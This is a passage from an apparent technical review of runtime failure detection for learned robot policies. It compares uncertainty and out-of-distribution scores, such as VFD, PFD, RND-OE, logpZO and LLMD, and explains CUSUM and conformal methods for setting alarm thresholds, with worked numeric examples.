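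The entropy depends on the cell width, which is set to a fixed fraction of the range of actions in successful rollouts. With cells 10 cm wide, the ten spread-out samples above would all share one cell and have an entropy of zero. With very narrow cells, ten slightly different versions of one good grasp could each fill their own cell and reach the maximum entropy. That maximum also depends on the number of samples, and is 3.32 bits for ten samples and 5 bits for 32.

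STAC, which compares successive plans, reacts both when a policy settles on one of two grasps and when it switches between them. ACE falls when the policy settles, but it can stay near zero when the policy switches, because each batch is concentrated on one grasp.

Across the five tasks, ACE averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.68 for STAC. ACE was much more accurate than STAC when the robot was folding a rope into a pretzel shape (0.82 to 0.67), but less accurate when it was pushing a chair (0.80 to 0.88). Römer, Kobras and colleagues chose the averaging window and type of threshold that gave each method its best overall result on these tasks, so both methods' figures may be optimistic.

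### Comparing two flow-based policies

Many VLAs generate actions by flow matching. They start with a chunk of random numbers and change it in small steps until it is a usable action chunk. At each step, the network computes a velocity, which gives the direction and speed of the change. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compare these velocities between two policies. They fine-tune the same pretrained model twice, with the data in a different order each time, and call the resulting score velocity-field disagreement (VFD):

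VFD = average of Σ s/(1 − s) × ‖v₁(x) − v₂(x)‖² × Δs

Here s runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1, for a finished chunk, x is the partly formed chunk at s, v₁ and v₂ are the two policies' velocities there, and Δs is the step size. The average is over different samples of starting noise. Only the first policy controls the robot. The monitor follows that policy's path from noise to action and computes the second policy's velocity at the same points.

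The weight s/(1 − s) is 0.25 at s = 0.2 and 4 at s = 0.8, so the same mismatch counts sixteen times as much near the end. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues derive this weight by proving that, for exact velocity fields, the sum approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the steps shrink. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, here the two policies' action distributions. At each s, the slopes of the two log-probability curves differ by s/(1 − s) times the difference in velocity. The divergence grows at a rate equal to the average product of these two differences, which gives the weighted square in the formula. Real networks only approximate exact velocity fields, and two policies are a small sample of those that could fit the data.

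VFD handles the case of two good grasps because it compares whole distributions. If both policies sample each grasp half the time, their velocities match and the score is near zero. If one policy does this and the other aims between the grasps, the velocities differ even though the mean actions are the same.

The researchers tested VFD with SmolVLA on 1,800 rollouts from LIBERO-Plus, the simulated tasks in which one aspect of the scene changes at a time. They set each task's threshold at the 90th percentile of the peak scores in 20 successful rollouts without changes. SmolVLA succeeded in 79 percent of rollouts without changes. The table gives percentages, except for balanced accuracy.

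| Change | Task success | Failures without an alarm (VFD) | Successes with a false alarm (VFD) | Balanced accuracy, VFD / ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 34 | 10 | 46 | 0.72 / 0.73 |
| Sensor noise | 37 | 6 | 34 | 0.80 / 0.74 |
| Robot's starting position | 39 | 9 | 35 | 0.78 / 0.76 |
| Background | 55 | 6 | 40 | 0.77 / 0.74 |
| Lighting | 60 | 6 | 34 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| Object layout | 64 | 14 | 23 | 0.81 / 0.74 |
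| Instruction wording | 6 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The results exclude changed instructions because almost every rollout with them failed. For the other changes, VFD missed few failures, but its false alarm rate was two to five times the 10 percent target. Disagreement evidently also rises in changed scenes that the policy can handle. On a real arm with unfamiliar objects in the background, VFD caught 60 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 13 percent of successes, while ACE caught 22 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 15 percent of successes.

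SmolVLA takes 170 milliseconds to generate a chunk, and the standard version of VFD adds 89 milliseconds. A reduced version, which compares one sample at one point on the path, adds 32 milliseconds and lowers balanced accuracy on the real arm from 0.73 to 0.70. Using four policies instead of two raises balanced accuracy to 0.78 but adds 251 milliseconds.

### Disturbing the weights of one policy

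Römer, Seeliger and colleagues also tried replacing the second policy with a copy of the first that had random noise added to its weights. Balanced accuracy was 0.68, only slightly below that of the reduced version with two trained policies. Lee and Har build their whole method, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), on such copies. For selected weight matrices W, each copy uses

W′ = W + (σ/√d) A Bᵀ

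where d is the number of inputs to the layer, σ sets the strength of the change, and A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers with 64 columns each. Narrow matrices save memory. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, they need about 262,000 random numbers instead of 4.2 million.

PFD runs the original policy and four altered copies from the same starting noise, so any difference between their actions comes from the weights. The copies stay the same throughout a rollout. The score is the ensemble variance given earlier, averaged over the last five chunks. Lee and Har reason that nearby versions of a policy should agree where the demonstrations firmly determine what to do. The altered copies provide less direct evidence than a trained ensemble, because they were not themselves trained to fit the demonstrations.

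A test of PFD with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, another set of modified simulation tasks, used 6,000 rollouts in twelve groups. PFD had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.843 for ACE and 0.814 for the plain variance of sampled actions. It did better than plain variance in all twelve groups but better than ACE in only six. One group accounts for most of its lead over ACE, and without that group the averages differ by 0.006. ACE also used only five samples, which limits its entropy to 2.32 bits per step, so it might do better with a larger batch.

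PFD needs no training, but the user has to choose σ. The best value was 0.6 for π0.5 in simulation, 0.05 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.1 for a version of π0.5 on a real arm. With σ = 0.3 on that arm, AUROC fell to 0.40, worse than chance. Lee and Har chose σ by how well it separated successes from failures, using 20 successful and 10 failed rollouts for the real arm. A user with no recorded failures would have to guess σ.

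The arm was trained on a green cup, then tested with σ = 0.1 on 50 rollouts with a black cup. PFD had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.803 for plain variance and 0.716 for ACE.

### Estimating coverage from a single unchanged policy

Keller and colleagues estimate directly how well the demonstrations cover a situation. They run the trained policy once on observations from its training data and store the embeddings. A small added program, which they call a head, then compares each new embedding with the stored ones. The similarity between two embeddings z and z′ is k = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly it falls with distance, and the score is

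u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

Z stands for the stored embeddings, K holds the similarities between them, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The formula gives the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty is lower near its data. With one stored embedding, it reduces to 1 − k²/(1 + λ), where k is the similarity to that embedding. For λ = 0.001, the score is 0.001 at the stored embedding, 0.75 where the similarity is 0.5, and close to 1 far away. The formula doesn't include actions, so it measures how unfamiliar the policy's embedding is rather than how uncertain the policy is about which action to take.

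The researchers tried one head on the part of SmolVLA that combines images and text (the context head) and another near the action output (the decoder head). First they tested whether tasks with higher uncertainty in the starting scene had lower success rates. The rank correlation, with its sign reversed so that 1 is best, was 0.77 for the context head, 0.75 for the decoder head, 0.75 for VFD and 0.43 for ACE. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues had reported 0.71 for VFD in a similar test.

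However, just counting the demonstrations of each task gave 0.82. A score can do well on this test mostly by separating tasks with training data from tasks without it. ACE may have benefited from this too, because its values correlated with the demonstration counts at 0.64 before extra training. After each task had some demonstrations, that correlation fell to 0.21, while VFD's was 0.82.

Predicting which starting scenes within a task would lead to failure was much harder. AUROC was 0.61 for the decoder head, 0.57 for the context head and 0.55 for VFD, with ACE near or below 0.5. Part of the difficulty was chance, since 44 percent of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting scene, which no score based on that scene could predict.

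In another test, Keller and colleagues disturbed rollouts from step 100 and compared the scores over the next 50 steps with those of undisturbed rollouts. Average AUROC was 0.80 for the context head, 0.79 for the decoder head and 0.76 for VFD. All three detected heavy image noise almost perfectly and a pushed arm fairly well (0.85 to 0.88). They were weaker on a frozen wrist camera image (0.65 to 0.70) and close to chance after a small bump to the main camera (0.54 to 0.58).

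Separate heads for each input can detect a fault that the combined scores miss. When the robot's reported hand position was off by 3 cm at the start, AUROC was 0.50 for the context head and 0.62 for both the decoder head and VFD. A head that read only the robot's reported position and joint data reached 1.00. Separate heads also show which input is unusual.

But an unusual input may be harmless. Some changes that the decoder head detected almost perfectly lowered success by less than 20 percentage points, while others made every rollout fail.

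### What each method needs

| Method | Access | Second trained policy | Preparation | Extra computing per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble variance | Actions | Yes, at least one | Train every policy | One run per added policy |
| Plain sampling or ACE | Repeated samples of actions | No | ACE: choose a cell width | A batch of chunks |
| VFD | Velocities during generation | Yes | Fine-tune a second copy | 32 to 89 ms with two SmolVLAs |
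| PFD | Weights | No | Choose σ, so far with known failures | Four more runs |
| Context head | Embeddings and training data | No | Fit again after each policy update | A comparison with stored embeddings |

Someone who can only send images to a policy and receive actions is limited to sampling. For someone with access to the embeddings and training data, the context head takes the least compute. Keller and colleagues report that it scored 500 starting scenes in 0.8 minutes, while VFD took 38.8 minutes, or about 4.7 seconds per scene. However, they used a fuller version of VFD and older graphics cards than Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, whose standard version adds less than a tenth of a second. The context head's speed advantage during a rollout is therefore probably much smaller than in this comparison.

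### Whether uncertainty rises before a failure

These experiments show that uncertainty is often higher in failed rollouts, but they provide much less evidence that it rises early enough to prevent the failure. In the tests of VFD, correct alarms came on average at 32 percent of the longest rollout's length on LIBERO-Plus and 51 percent on the real arm. But these times are measured from the start of the rollout. An alarm halfway through may come before or after the mistake, because a robot that has dropped an object often keeps moving until time runs out.

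Lee and Har show two simulated failures and one real failure in which PFD's score crosses the threshold before the task fails, but they selected these as illustrations. Keller and colleagues state that their tests do not establish that a warning comes before failure. A proper test would mark the step at which each mistake happens and compare it with the time of the alarm.

The stuck gripper shows why an alarm might come late. In every demonstration, the closing fingers pass through the same half-shut width at which they are now stuck. A policy that receives only the latest image can't distinguish stuck fingers from closing ones, so its uncertainty may stay low until the empty hand rises. ACE also would not detect uncertainty about the gripper command, because it uses only hand positions.

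A policy can also remain certain throughout a failure. Suppose the mug was always at 12 cm in the demonstrations and is now at 22 cm. If the policy has learned to reach for the usual place, five samples might be 11.9, 12.0, 12.0, 12.0 and 12.1 cm. Their variance is 0.004 cm², yet every one misses the mug by about 10 cm. A second policy trained on the same demonstrations may have learned to reach for the same place and so agree with the first.

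Something similar may have happened in the LIBERO-PRO group that accounts for most of PFD's lead over ACE. After the objects moved, π0.5 succeeded in only 21 percent of rollouts. AUROC was 0.428 for ACE and 0.484 for plain variance, so failures tended to have slightly lower uncertainty than successes. PFD's AUROC was 0.640. Lee and Har show this kind of error in another group, where the policy picks up a bowl and puts it down where the plate used to be. PFD raised an alarm there, which suggests that disturbing the weights can reveal some learned habits that sampling misses.

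Confident failures also occur when the scene has not changed. On PushT, under the same conditions as in training, the policy succeeded in only 20 percent of rollouts, and VFD caught 38 percent of the failures. A lower threshold would catch more failures but would also raise more false alarms. For ACE on the moved objects, a threshold low enough to catch most failures would also raise alarms on most successes, so lowering it would not be worthwhile.

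## Scoring how unfamiliar a situation is

A robot policy can make consistent plans and show little uncertainty even when it is wrong, for example when it reaches for the place where a mug used to stand. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score compares the robot's observation with recordings of normal operation, so it can still reveal that the mug's new position is unusual. OOD scores differ mainly in how they summarize the recordings, from a simple mean and covariance to a trained neural network.

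### Unusual combinations of readings

Suppose two motors lift an arm together, and a monitor measures each motor's current in standard deviations from its normal average. A heavy load raises both currents, so in normal operation they have a correlation of 0.9. If both readings are 2, the arm is probably carrying something heavy. If one is 2 and the other is −2, one motor may be carrying the whole load because the other has come loose. Checking each current separately would not distinguish these cases, and neither value is unusual alone, since a Gaussian reading lies at least two standard deviations from its average about 5 percent of the time.

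The squared Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. It has the same form as the chi-square score for residuals, D² = νᵀS⁻¹ν, but here ν is the gap between the current readings and their recorded mean, and S is the covariance of the readings. For the two motors it becomes

D² = (x₁² + x₂² − 1.8x₁x₂)/0.19

The pair (2, 2) scores 0.8/0.19 = 4.2, and the pair (2, −2) scores 15.2/0.19 = 80. Only the second score exceeds 5.99, the 5 percent limit for two Gaussian readings, and raises an alarm.

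The formula treats normal data as one oval cloud around its mean, which can be badly wrong for a task with several solutions. In the earlier example with equally common grasps at −10 and +10 cm, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 10 cm. A hand at 0, where no demonstration put it, scores 0, while a hand at either demonstrated position scores 1.

### Density and reconstruction error

Kernel density estimation avoids the single cloud by placing a small bump over every recorded example and averaging the bumps. Apart from a constant factor, the density at x is

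p(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−(x − xᵢ)²/2h²)

where the xᵢ are the n recorded examples and h is the width of the bumps. The score is −ln p(x). With h = 2 cm, it is 0.7 at either grasp and 12.5 at the empty place between them. The choice of h matters a great deal. With h = 10 cm, the bumps run together, and the empty place scores 0.50 while the grasps score 0.57.

This method works for a few readings but not for many, because the number of examples needed to cover a space grows roughly exponentially with its dimensions. In the experiments in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a policy's input consists of 274 to 6,220 numbers. PCA-kmeans, a less demanding substitute in the paper's comparison, keeps only the directions in which the training data vary most, sorts the data into 64 clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster center.

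An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. It learns the regularities of normal data during training, so it rebuilds inputs that lack them poorly. The squared reconstruction error is the score. For the two motor currents, a simple autoencoder could store only their average and output it twice. It would rebuild (2, 2) perfectly but turn (2, −2) into (0, 0), with an error of 2² + 2² = 8.

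The same autoencoder would also rebuild (20, 20) perfectly, although no normal load comes close to it and its squared Mahalanobis distance is 421. Larger autoencoders have this weakness too, because a network that has learned to copy normal inputs may copy some abnormal ones just as well.

### Patterns over time

All of these scores can miss a fault that leaves each reading looking normal but changes the order of the readings. For example, a sensor might make ten errors, five of +1 and five of −1. In the order + + − + − − + + − −, neighboring errors are almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.1. If all five positive errors come first, the correlation is 0.7, but the mean and variance are the same. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that a smudge on a camera lens can cause this kind of lasting error.

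The detector DEXTER scores windows of ten steps. For each reading separately, it computes a large set of statistics over the window, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between neighboring values. An isolation forest, which is a collection of random decision trees, then scores these statistics. Each tree keeps splitting the training data at random values until the points are separated. An unusual point tends to end up alone after a few splits, so a short path through the trees means a high anomaly score. DEXTER averages the scores of all readings.

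Nasvytis and colleagues tested DEXTER on rollouts that began with independent random noise. At some point in each rollout, they made the noise correlated over time without making it stronger. On a signal that consisted only of this noise, DEXTER reached an AUROC of 0.89 when each value depended on the previous one and 0.83 when each depended on the value two steps earlier. PEDM, the ensemble of learned motion models described earlier, scored 0.51 and 0.50, about the same as guessing.

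PEDM detected sudden, severe changes much faster than DEXTER. In Cartpole, a simulated pole-balancing task, the researchers added a cumulative-sum rule to both detectors and introduced five severe disturbances, such as a constant offset in the motor command. PEDM detected each one in an average of 1 to 3 steps, while DEXTER took 50 to 200. DEXTER would also miss the motor pair (2, −2) if each current kept its usual pattern over time, because it never compares the two currents with each other.

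### Why monitors score embeddings

A score computed on raw images gives every pixel the same weight. Suppose a camera image has 96 by 96 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. A mug missing from the robot's hand changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each, which adds 25 to the sum of squared differences. A slightly darker tablecloth changes half of the image by 0.2 and adds 184, so the harmless change scores about seven times as high as the lost mug.

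The policy's own image encoder, which turns an image into an embedding, learned from the demonstrations which details help to choose an action. It is more likely to keep the position of the mug than the shade of the cloth. A change that doesn't alter the embedding can't affect the action. Römer, Kobras and colleagues therefore expect unusual embeddings to predict failure better than unusual images do. They also note that a score built on an already trained encoder needs little data of its own.

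The argument is plausible, but the paper's main comparison includes no score on raw images, so it does not show how large the advantage is. The advantage also depends on the encoder. If every demonstration used the same tablecloth, the encoder was not trained to ignore it, and a new cloth may shift the embedding a lot. An encoder can also discard something that matters, such as a crack in the mug's handle, and then no score computed from its embeddings will detect it.

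### Three scores for learned policies

**RND-OE.** Random network distillation uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, so its output is arbitrary but fixed for each input. The second learns to imitate the first on normal data. The score is the distance between their outputs:

score(z) = ‖f(z) − g(z)‖

where z is the input, g is the fixed network and f is the imitator. As a toy example, let z be a single number, let g compute z², and let f be a straight line. If the normal inputs are 0 and 1, training gives f(z) = z. The score is 0 at both of these inputs, 0.25 halfway between them, and 6 at z = 3, where nothing taught f what g does.

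Römer, Kobras and colleagues apply this to the policy's embeddings in RND-OE, the second score in their monitor FIPER. They trained the imitator for each task on 50 successful rollouts in simulation or 10 on a real robot, then used the same rollouts to set the alarm threshold. Reusing the rollouts can make the threshold too low, because scores tend to be lower on training data than on new data, but the researchers report that it worked well.

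**logpZO.** Xu and colleagues train a flow, a network that moves a point in many small steps, to turn the embeddings and joint readings from successful demonstrations into standard Gaussian noise. The monitor scores a new observation by passing it through the flow and computing ‖Z‖², the squared length of the resulting vector Z. If the hand's height in the demonstrations had a mean of 12 cm and a standard deviation of 2 cm, the flow would only need to subtract 12 and divide by 2. A height of 13 cm would become 0.5 and score 0.25, and a height of 20 cm would become 4 and score 16. For data with a single Gaussian distribution, the score equals the squared Mahalanobis distance, but a flow can also transform more complicated distributions into Gaussian noise.

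The exact density of an observation also includes a factor for how strongly the flow stretches or squeezes the space around that point. Xu and colleagues leave it out because it is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The omission matters in the example with two grasps. A flow along a line can't change the order of points, so if half of the data lie on each side of the mug, the flow maps the empty place in the middle to the middle of the noise. That place gets a score of 0, the lowest possible, as it did with the Mahalanobis distance.

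**LLMD.** Last-layer Mahalanobis distance, from Seligmann and colleagues, computes D² from the features a VLA produces just before its output, with one list of features for each future action in the chunk. The monitor estimates a separate mean and covariance for each position in the chunk from the data used to fine-tune the policy. During a rollout, it computes D² at every position and takes the highest value. Using one mean and covariance for all positions was clearly worse, lowering the area under the precision-recall curve from 1.00 to 0.67 on a real kitchen task with X-VLA.

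These features also depend on the random noise from which the VLA generates its actions. LLMD therefore always uses the same noise sample and reads the features at the start of generation, so they vary only with the observation. The result can still depend on which sample the user fixes. For π0.5 on the kitchen task, the area averaged 0.62 over three samples, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.82.

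Seligmann and colleagues also computed the other two scores on the features they had chosen for LLMD. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over six real tasks, and the preparation time.

| Score | X-VLA | π0.5 | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 0.92 | 0.73 | 153 minutes |
| logpZO | 0.90 | 0.76 | 183 minutes |
| LLMD | 0.91 | 0.72 | 70 minutes |

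The differences in accuracy are too small to favor any of the three, so a builder with access to the fine-tuning data can start with LLMD, which needs no extra training. RND-OE needs only a set of successful rollouts. The choice of features had a much larger effect. Random network distillation's result with π0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.49 when it used features from all stages of generation, with fresh noise each time.

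### FAIL-Detect

The most extensive comparison of such scores is FAIL-Detect, the framework in which Xu and colleagues introduced logpZO. It computes a score from successful demonstrations and then sets a threshold that varies over the course of the task, using other successful rollouts. The researchers tried nine scores in this role:

- logpZO and a version that estimates the full density
- random network distillation on observations and planned actions together
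- the curvature of the path that an observation takes through a flow
- two networks that learn to estimate their own uncertainty
- the smoothness of the planned movement
- PCA-kmeans
- STAC, which compares successive plans and kept its own constant threshold

The four simulated tasks were placing a square nut on a rod, moving a can, assembling a frame with a hanging tool, and passing a hammer between two arms. Partway through some rollouts, the main camera jumped up 10 cm, as if someone had bumped it. On a real two-armed robot, one task was to fold a red towel, and in the changed version the towel was crumpled and had a blue spatula beside it. The other task was to set a fallen cup upright and wipe up the spill, and in the changed version the cleaning towel was green instead of white. The main policy had 1,000 or 2,000 test rollouts in each simulated condition, but only 20 or 50 in each real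 one.

The best score in each condition had an average balanced accuracy of about 0.76 in simulation and 0.74 on the real robot. A single score chosen in advance should average less. logpZO was the most reliable choice, coming first in at least 9 of 16 comparisons in simulation (two measures of accuracy in eight conditions), while STAC came first in four and random network distillation in two. In a separate test on five other tasks, Römer, Kobras and colleagues measured an average balanced accuracy of 0.69 for logpZO, 0.67 for RND-OE and 0.61 for PCA-kmeans. logpZO's accuracy ranged from 0.55 on PushT to 0.92 on pushing a chair.

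logpZO was also fast, at 0.04 seconds per step on the nut task. STAC took 1.45 seconds with 256 sampled plans, too slow for the real robot. STAC's alarms came late as well, after 352 steps on average, although a successful rollout took only 151. Much of that delay was due to the constant threshold on its running total. When Xu and colleagues gave STAC a time-varying threshold like the one for the other scores, its average detection time fell to 119 steps. The main results therefore compare thresholds as well as scores, and they make STAC look worse than it needs to be.

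In several failed rollouts that Xu and colleagues illustrate, logpZO jumps when something visibly goes wrong, such as when the nut slips out of the gripper or the arms drop the hammer. The alarms are therefore easy to interpret, but they detect mistakes rather than predict them. The researchers also noticed that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple joint data, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

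### Unfamiliar scenes in which the robot succeeds

In simulation, the thresholds from normal rollouts still worked after the camera moved. On the real robot, most scores did worse with these thresholds when the scene had changed, and some raised an alarm in every successful rollout. The policy still folded the crumpled towel in 58 percent of attempts. Xu and colleagues got better results by recalibrating on successes from the changed scene, but that requires someone to anticipate the change and record rollouts with it. They also argue that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. Counting them as failures is reasonable where a jerky arm is dangerous, but it changes what the detector has to detect.

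The main objection to OOD scores is that an unfamiliar scene need not lead to failure. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran OpenVLA on five simulated household tasks, with 100 rollouts per condition, and changed only the image that the policy received. The starting positions, instructions, physics and success criterion stayed the same. OpenVLA succeeded in 57 rollouts with normal images, in 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image, and in all 100 when the image's colors were rescaled.

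A perfect novelty detector would raise an alarm in every rollout with a changed image and in no other. The table shows how well such a detector would predict failure. The first row uses success rates from FAIL-Detect's nut task, which were 90 percent normally and 63 percent after the camera moved, scaled to 100 rollouts per condition.

| Rollouts | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Balanced accuracy |
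|---|---|---|---|
| Nut task, normal and moved camera | 37 of 47 | 90 of 153 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA, normal and black rectangle | 83 of 126 | 57 of 74 | 0.71 |
| OpenVLA, normal and changed colors | 0 of 43 | 57 of 157 | 0.18 |
| OpenVLA, all three conditions | 83 of 126 | 57 of 174 | 0.49 |

The detector recognizes unfamiliar images equally well in every row, but as a failure detector it ranges from useful to worse than guessing. A tester who chooses only harmful changes will therefore make any novelty score look good. The result for changed colors calls for some caution, because Mahato and Ren do not explain why the policy did so much better with them than with normal images, and all of their rollouts used the same random seed. But even if changed colors had left the success rate unchanged at 57 percent, the detector's balanced accuracy in that row would be exactly 0.5, which is no better than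 guessing.

A real score can do better than this imaginary detector because it measures how unfamiliar a scene is, and larger changes tend to do more harm. A failing robot also often creates unfamiliar scenes of its own. Römer, Kobras and colleagues sorted rollouts by whether the scene was familiar and whether the robot succeeded. RND-OE scores were higher on average for failures in familiar scenes than for successes in unfamiliar ones, and the gap was larger than for logpZO or PCA-kmeans. But these averages can hide a lot of overlap between the groups. PCA-kmeans raised false alarms in 76 percent of successful rollouts. On PushT, RND-OE's correct alarms came on average only 2 percent of the way into the rollout, too early to reflect anything the robot had done.

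### Familiar scenes in which the robot fails

The 43 failures with normal images show the opposite error. Nothing about the scene was new when these rollouts began, so a novelty score would be expected to stay low until the policy made a mistake, and perhaps even afterward. Such failures are common. The policy that Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested failed in 40 percent of rollouts on the familiar version of a simulated task in which a robot stacks three blocks.

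Whether the score rises after the mistake depends on what the mistake looks like. If the mug slips and rolls to the edge of the table, the image soon differs from every demonstration and the score rises. But if the demonstrations include picking up both a mug and a bowl, and the robot picks up the mug when instructed to pick up the bowl, every image resembles a successful rollout, so a score computed only from images stays low to the end.

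The stuck gripper is an intermediate case. A score based on single images probably stays low until the empty hand rises, for the same reason the policy's uncertainty does. A score based on a window of finger widths could reveal the fault sooner. In the demonstrations, the fingers rest when they are fully open or closed around the handle, but they only pass through the width at which they are now stuck. By step 50, a ten-step window would contain only that width, which is unusual even though the width and motionless fingers are each ordinary on their own.

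## Combining signals and setting the alarm threshold

A stuck motor can keep a score high for the rest of a rollout, while a sleeve passing in front of the camera raises it only for a moment. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first high score would do so in both cases. Many monitors therefore add up the score over several steps and compare the total with a threshold.

### Adding up evidence over time

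The simplest way to combine scores over time is with a sliding window, which sums the most recent scores and drops older ones. Römer, Kobras and colleagues compared sliding windows with two alternatives from earlier monitors. Using only the current score caused false alarms in most successful rollouts. Summing every score since the start, as STAC does, made alarms much later. It could raise accuracy, but mainly because failed rollouts ran longer.

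The best window length depends on the score. Römer, Kobras and colleagues got their best overall results with a window of one score for RND-OE, which measures how unfamiliar an observation is, and 45 for ACE, which measures the policy's uncertainty. Their combined monitor, FIPER, uses windows of 25 and 50 scores, with one score for each chunk the policy generates. The longest rollouts contain only 38 chunks on PushT and 22 in the chair-pushing task, so on these tasks the 50-score window never drops a score and is effectively a running total.

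Page's cumulative sum (CUSUM) needs no window length. At each step it adds the new score, subtracts a fixed allowance called the slack, and replaces any negative total with zero:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the score, measured in standard deviations above its normal average, and k is the slack. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose the gap between commanded and measured finger width averages 0 in normal operation and 1.5 after the gripper motor sticks, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. Without noise, the CUSUM total stays at zero until the fault, then grows by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 per step and triggers the alarm on the sixth affected reading, when it first exceeds 5. With Gaussian noise, a threshold of 3 on single readings would take 15 steps on average to detect the same fault. A single stray reading of 4 raises the CUSUM total only to 3.5, and seven normal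 steps bring it back to zero.

The slack determines which faults the monitor ignores. A lasting shift of 0.4 is smaller than the slack, so it builds up only by chance. The threshold has to suit the length of the task. If normal scores are independent and Gaussian, these settings give a false alarm about once every 940 steps, or in roughly one of every nine good rollouts of the 120-step mug task. Real scores tend to stay high or low for several steps in a row, which makes false alarms more frequent.

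### Setting a limit for the whole rollout

If 1 percent of normal steps cross the threshold and a rollout has 200 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent. To bring this down to 5 percent, the rate per step would have to be about 1 in 3,900. Fifty calibration rollouts contain 10,000 steps, and only two or three of them should exceed such a threshold, which is too few to estimate the threshold reliably. This calculation also treats the steps as independent, which they are not.

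Conformal prediction avoids both problems by counting rollouts instead of steps. The tester records the peak score of each successful calibration rollout and sorts the peaks. For M rollouts and a false-alarm limit δ, the threshold is the peak at position

⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 rollouts and a 5 percent limit, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, which is the highest peak. The reason this works is simple. If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions as the other 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak. The chance that the new one does, and so raises a false alarm, is 1 in 20.

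With ten rollouts, the formula puts the threshold at the eleventh-lowest peak, which doesn't exist. The lowest limit on the false-alarm rate that ten rollouts can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9 percent. The earlier example with twenty mug rollouts put the threshold at the second-highest peak, so 5 percent of the calibration rollouts would have raised an alarm. For new rollouts, that threshold guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 2/21, or about 9.5 percent.

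The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets a tester might record. With a 5 percent limit on false alarms and 19 rollouts, there is a 14 percent chance that the threshold's true false-alarm rate is above 10 percent. With 199 rollouts, that chance is below 1 percent.

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the score's distribution, so it also holds for windowed scores and CUSUM totals. It requires the calibration rollouts and the new one to be independent draws from the same conditions, with the same policy and score. The calibration rollouts must also be separate from any data used to train the score. FIPER doesn't meet this last condition because it calibrates on the rollouts used to train RND-OE. Römer, Kobras and colleagues also averaged their results over ten limits, from 1 to 10 percent. On the two real-robot tasks they had ten calibration rollouts, for which the formula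 gives a threshold only at the 10 percent limit.

### Thresholds that change during a task

Scores often rise at predictable moments, such as when a robot's fingers touch a mug. A constant threshold has to be above the highest normal peak, which makes it too high at moments when the score is normally low. FIPER and Xu et al. therefore both tried a conformal band, a threshold that follows the normal course of the score.

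To build a band, the tester splits the calibration rollouts into two groups. The first group gives the mean score at each step. For each rollout in the second group, the tester finds the largest gap between its score and that mean at any step. The same counting rule then selects one of these gaps, and the threshold at each step is the mean plus the selected gap. (The gap can also be scaled so that the band is wider where scores vary more.)

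Suppose the mean is 0.2 while the hand approaches the mug and 0.6 during contact, and the selected gap is 0.15. The threshold is then 0.35 during the approach and 0.75 during contact. A score of 0.5 during the approach raises an alarm, which a constant threshold of 0.75 would miss. The band limits false alarms over the whole rollout, just as a constant threshold does, but needs more data. A 5 percent limit takes 19 rollouts in the second group, or 38 in total if the groups are the same size.

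A band also depends on successful rollouts following a similar schedule. If the robot grasps the mug only on its second attempt, contact comes when the band is set for the low scores of a smooth lift, so a successful rollout may raise an alarm. Seligmann and colleagues used constant thresholds because the length of their drawer task varied a lot.

### What the limit does not cover

Conformal prediction limits false alarms in successful rollouts under unchanged conditions. It guarantees nothing about missed failures, since a threshold too high to ever trigger an alarm would also satisfy the limit. A tester would need a representative set of failures to guarantee a detection rate.

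The limit also fails when conditions change. In FIPER's tests, which mixed familiar and changed scenes, the limits averaged 5.5 percent, but the combined monitor raised false alarms in 13 percent of successful rollouts with constant thresholds and 16 percent with bands. Römer, Kobras and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to the changed scenes and suggest that larger, separate calibration sets could help. More rollouts from the old scene would make the threshold more precise for that scene, but they wouldn't restore the guarantee in a new one.

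A tester can restore it by recalibrating on successes from the new scene, which improved results for Xu and colleagues on a real robot. Collecting enough successes can take many attempts if the policy often fails there. At a 50 percent success rate, for example, 19 successes would take about 38 attempts. The new limit would also apply only to that scene.

If the robot stops at every alarm, recalibrating on rollouts from everyday use tends to lower the threshold each time and cause more false alarms. The stopped rollouts never finish, so the new calibration set contains only rollouts that stayed below the old threshold.

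The threshold can also be adjusted after every rollout. For a 5 percent target, the monitor could raise it by 0.95 units after each false alarm and lower it by 0.05 units after each success without an alarm. These changes cancel out when 5 percent of successes raise an alarm. But someone must judge whether each alarm was false, and the threshold rises only after false alarms have occurred. If the robot's successful rollouts gradually become jerkier, the threshold also rises, so the monitor comes to accept the jerkier motion.

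### Alarm if both, or alarm if either

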